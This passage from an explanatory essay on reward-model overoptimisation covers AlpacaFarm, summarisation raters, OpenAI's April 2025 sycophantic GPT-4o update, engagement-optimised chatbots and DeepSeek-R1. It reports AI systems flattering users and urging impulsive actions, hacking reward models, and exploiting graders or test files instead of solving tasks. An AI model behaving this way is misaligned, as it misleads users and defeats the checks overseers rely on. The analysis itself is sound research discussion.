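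The crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the one containing a list 69% of the time. After 40 steps of PPO on their preferences, the average answer had grown from 278 to 683 characters. When asked who made Berlin, the starting model answered that the German people did. The PPO model wrote a paragraph of history that wrongly called Otto von Bismarck, the first German chancellor, the city's mayor. Dubois and colleagues say it isn't clear whether their models became more accurate or knowledgeable. The policy's later decline must have had a cause other than growing length, because the average answer shrank to 624 characters after 80 steps and 496 after 200.

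Reward models can exaggerate the raters' preferences. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then checked whether others preferred the edited versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the 6.7B reward model preferred it only 63–66% of the time (the paper gives different figures in different places). A human-rated curve can reveal this error because the raters disagree with the reward model.

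Finding the raters' own errors requires another standard to compare their judgements with. In earlier work on summarisation, labellers had approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labellers closely and checked the labels against the researchers' judgements. On pairs of summaries from a supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. This suggests that the labels were about as good as the researchers' own. But neither this study nor AlpacaFarm plots such agreement against distance, which would show whether optimisation makes raters and researchers agree less.

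### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A ChatGPT update shows how the raters' part of the error can matter in a deployed system. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In an example Lambert gives, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

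OpenAI trains these updates with reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

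Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, and the company released the model based on the user results. Two days after completing the release, it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

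The case shows that reward signals and standard tests can improve in a production system while the answers get worse. Whether a study detects this depends heavily on its gold standard. Users' immediate reactions favoured the update, so a study that used the A/B test as its gold reward would have missed the problem. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

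The case does not show that quality peaked during training, which would require an earlier checkpoint from the same run to be better than the final one. OpenAI compared the update with the previous version, which it had trained on a different mix of rewards. The new mix may have been a worse proxy for quality from the first step, in which case stopping early would only have made the same fault milder. Neither account gives the KL divergence, the reward scores or the quality of intermediate checkpoints, so α and β cannot be fitted.

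If OpenAI has saved checkpoints, it could plot human ratings of each one's answers against its KL divergence from the starting model. The ratings would have to reflect more than whether an answer pleased the rater. OpenAI could, for example, follow the same users over several weeks.

### Other production systems

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a more controlled comparison. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether users would leave a "Love" reaction on a chatbot's message. They gave this reward more weight in two variants of the chatbot, and randomly assigned users to one of these or to a baseline. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the aggressive one. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that the chatbot had started to end conversations unnecessarily, particularly in the aggressive variant.

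With Love reactions as the gold reward, this curve was still rising at the strongest setting. Only reading the responses revealed the fault. Even if reactions had fallen, three variants would be too few to test a formula with two coefficients.

In another production system, user engagement did decline. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) covers 15 versions of a chat model that its developers optimised for engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The decline came with the twelfth version, which had a win rate of 70.7% according to the reward model. The developers then decided that later versions should stay below 65%, which is a form of early stopping that uses the proxy reward instead of KL. The limit is based on that one failure, though, and a more accurate reward model might justify a higher limit. Engagement is also a poor measure of quality, since a flattering chatbot might keep people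 talking for longer.

Public votes have a similar weakness. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji ranked second on Chatbot Arena. The version that Meta released to the public later ranked far lower, as Lambert recounts. He also describes a more cautious choice by Olmo 3's developers, who released a checkpoint of their open model that did better at mathematics, coding and reasoning instead of the ones with the highest chat scores from judge models. The best checkpoint thus depended on the gold standard, which is a practical reason to track several standards during training.

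*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports reward hacking during training with a helpfulness reward model, and illustrates how performance on complex reasoning can fall as a result. The gold measure is therefore reasoning, while the reward model scores helpfulness. Reasoning performance could fall because the reward model misjudged helpfulness, or because more helpful answers came at the expense of reasoning. Human ratings of helpfulness for the same checkpoints would distinguish the two explanations.

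Lambert calls the KL penalty the main practical defence against overoptimising a reward model. He also points to newer reward hacking in training where a program checks the result, and models exploit the grader or the test files instead of solving the task. Here the proxy is the check, and the gold reward is whether the model has done the task. The 2022 trends in α and β came from making learned reward models larger. A fixed set of tests has no comparable size to increase, so predicting when a policy will start exploiting loopholes in the tests would require new measurements.
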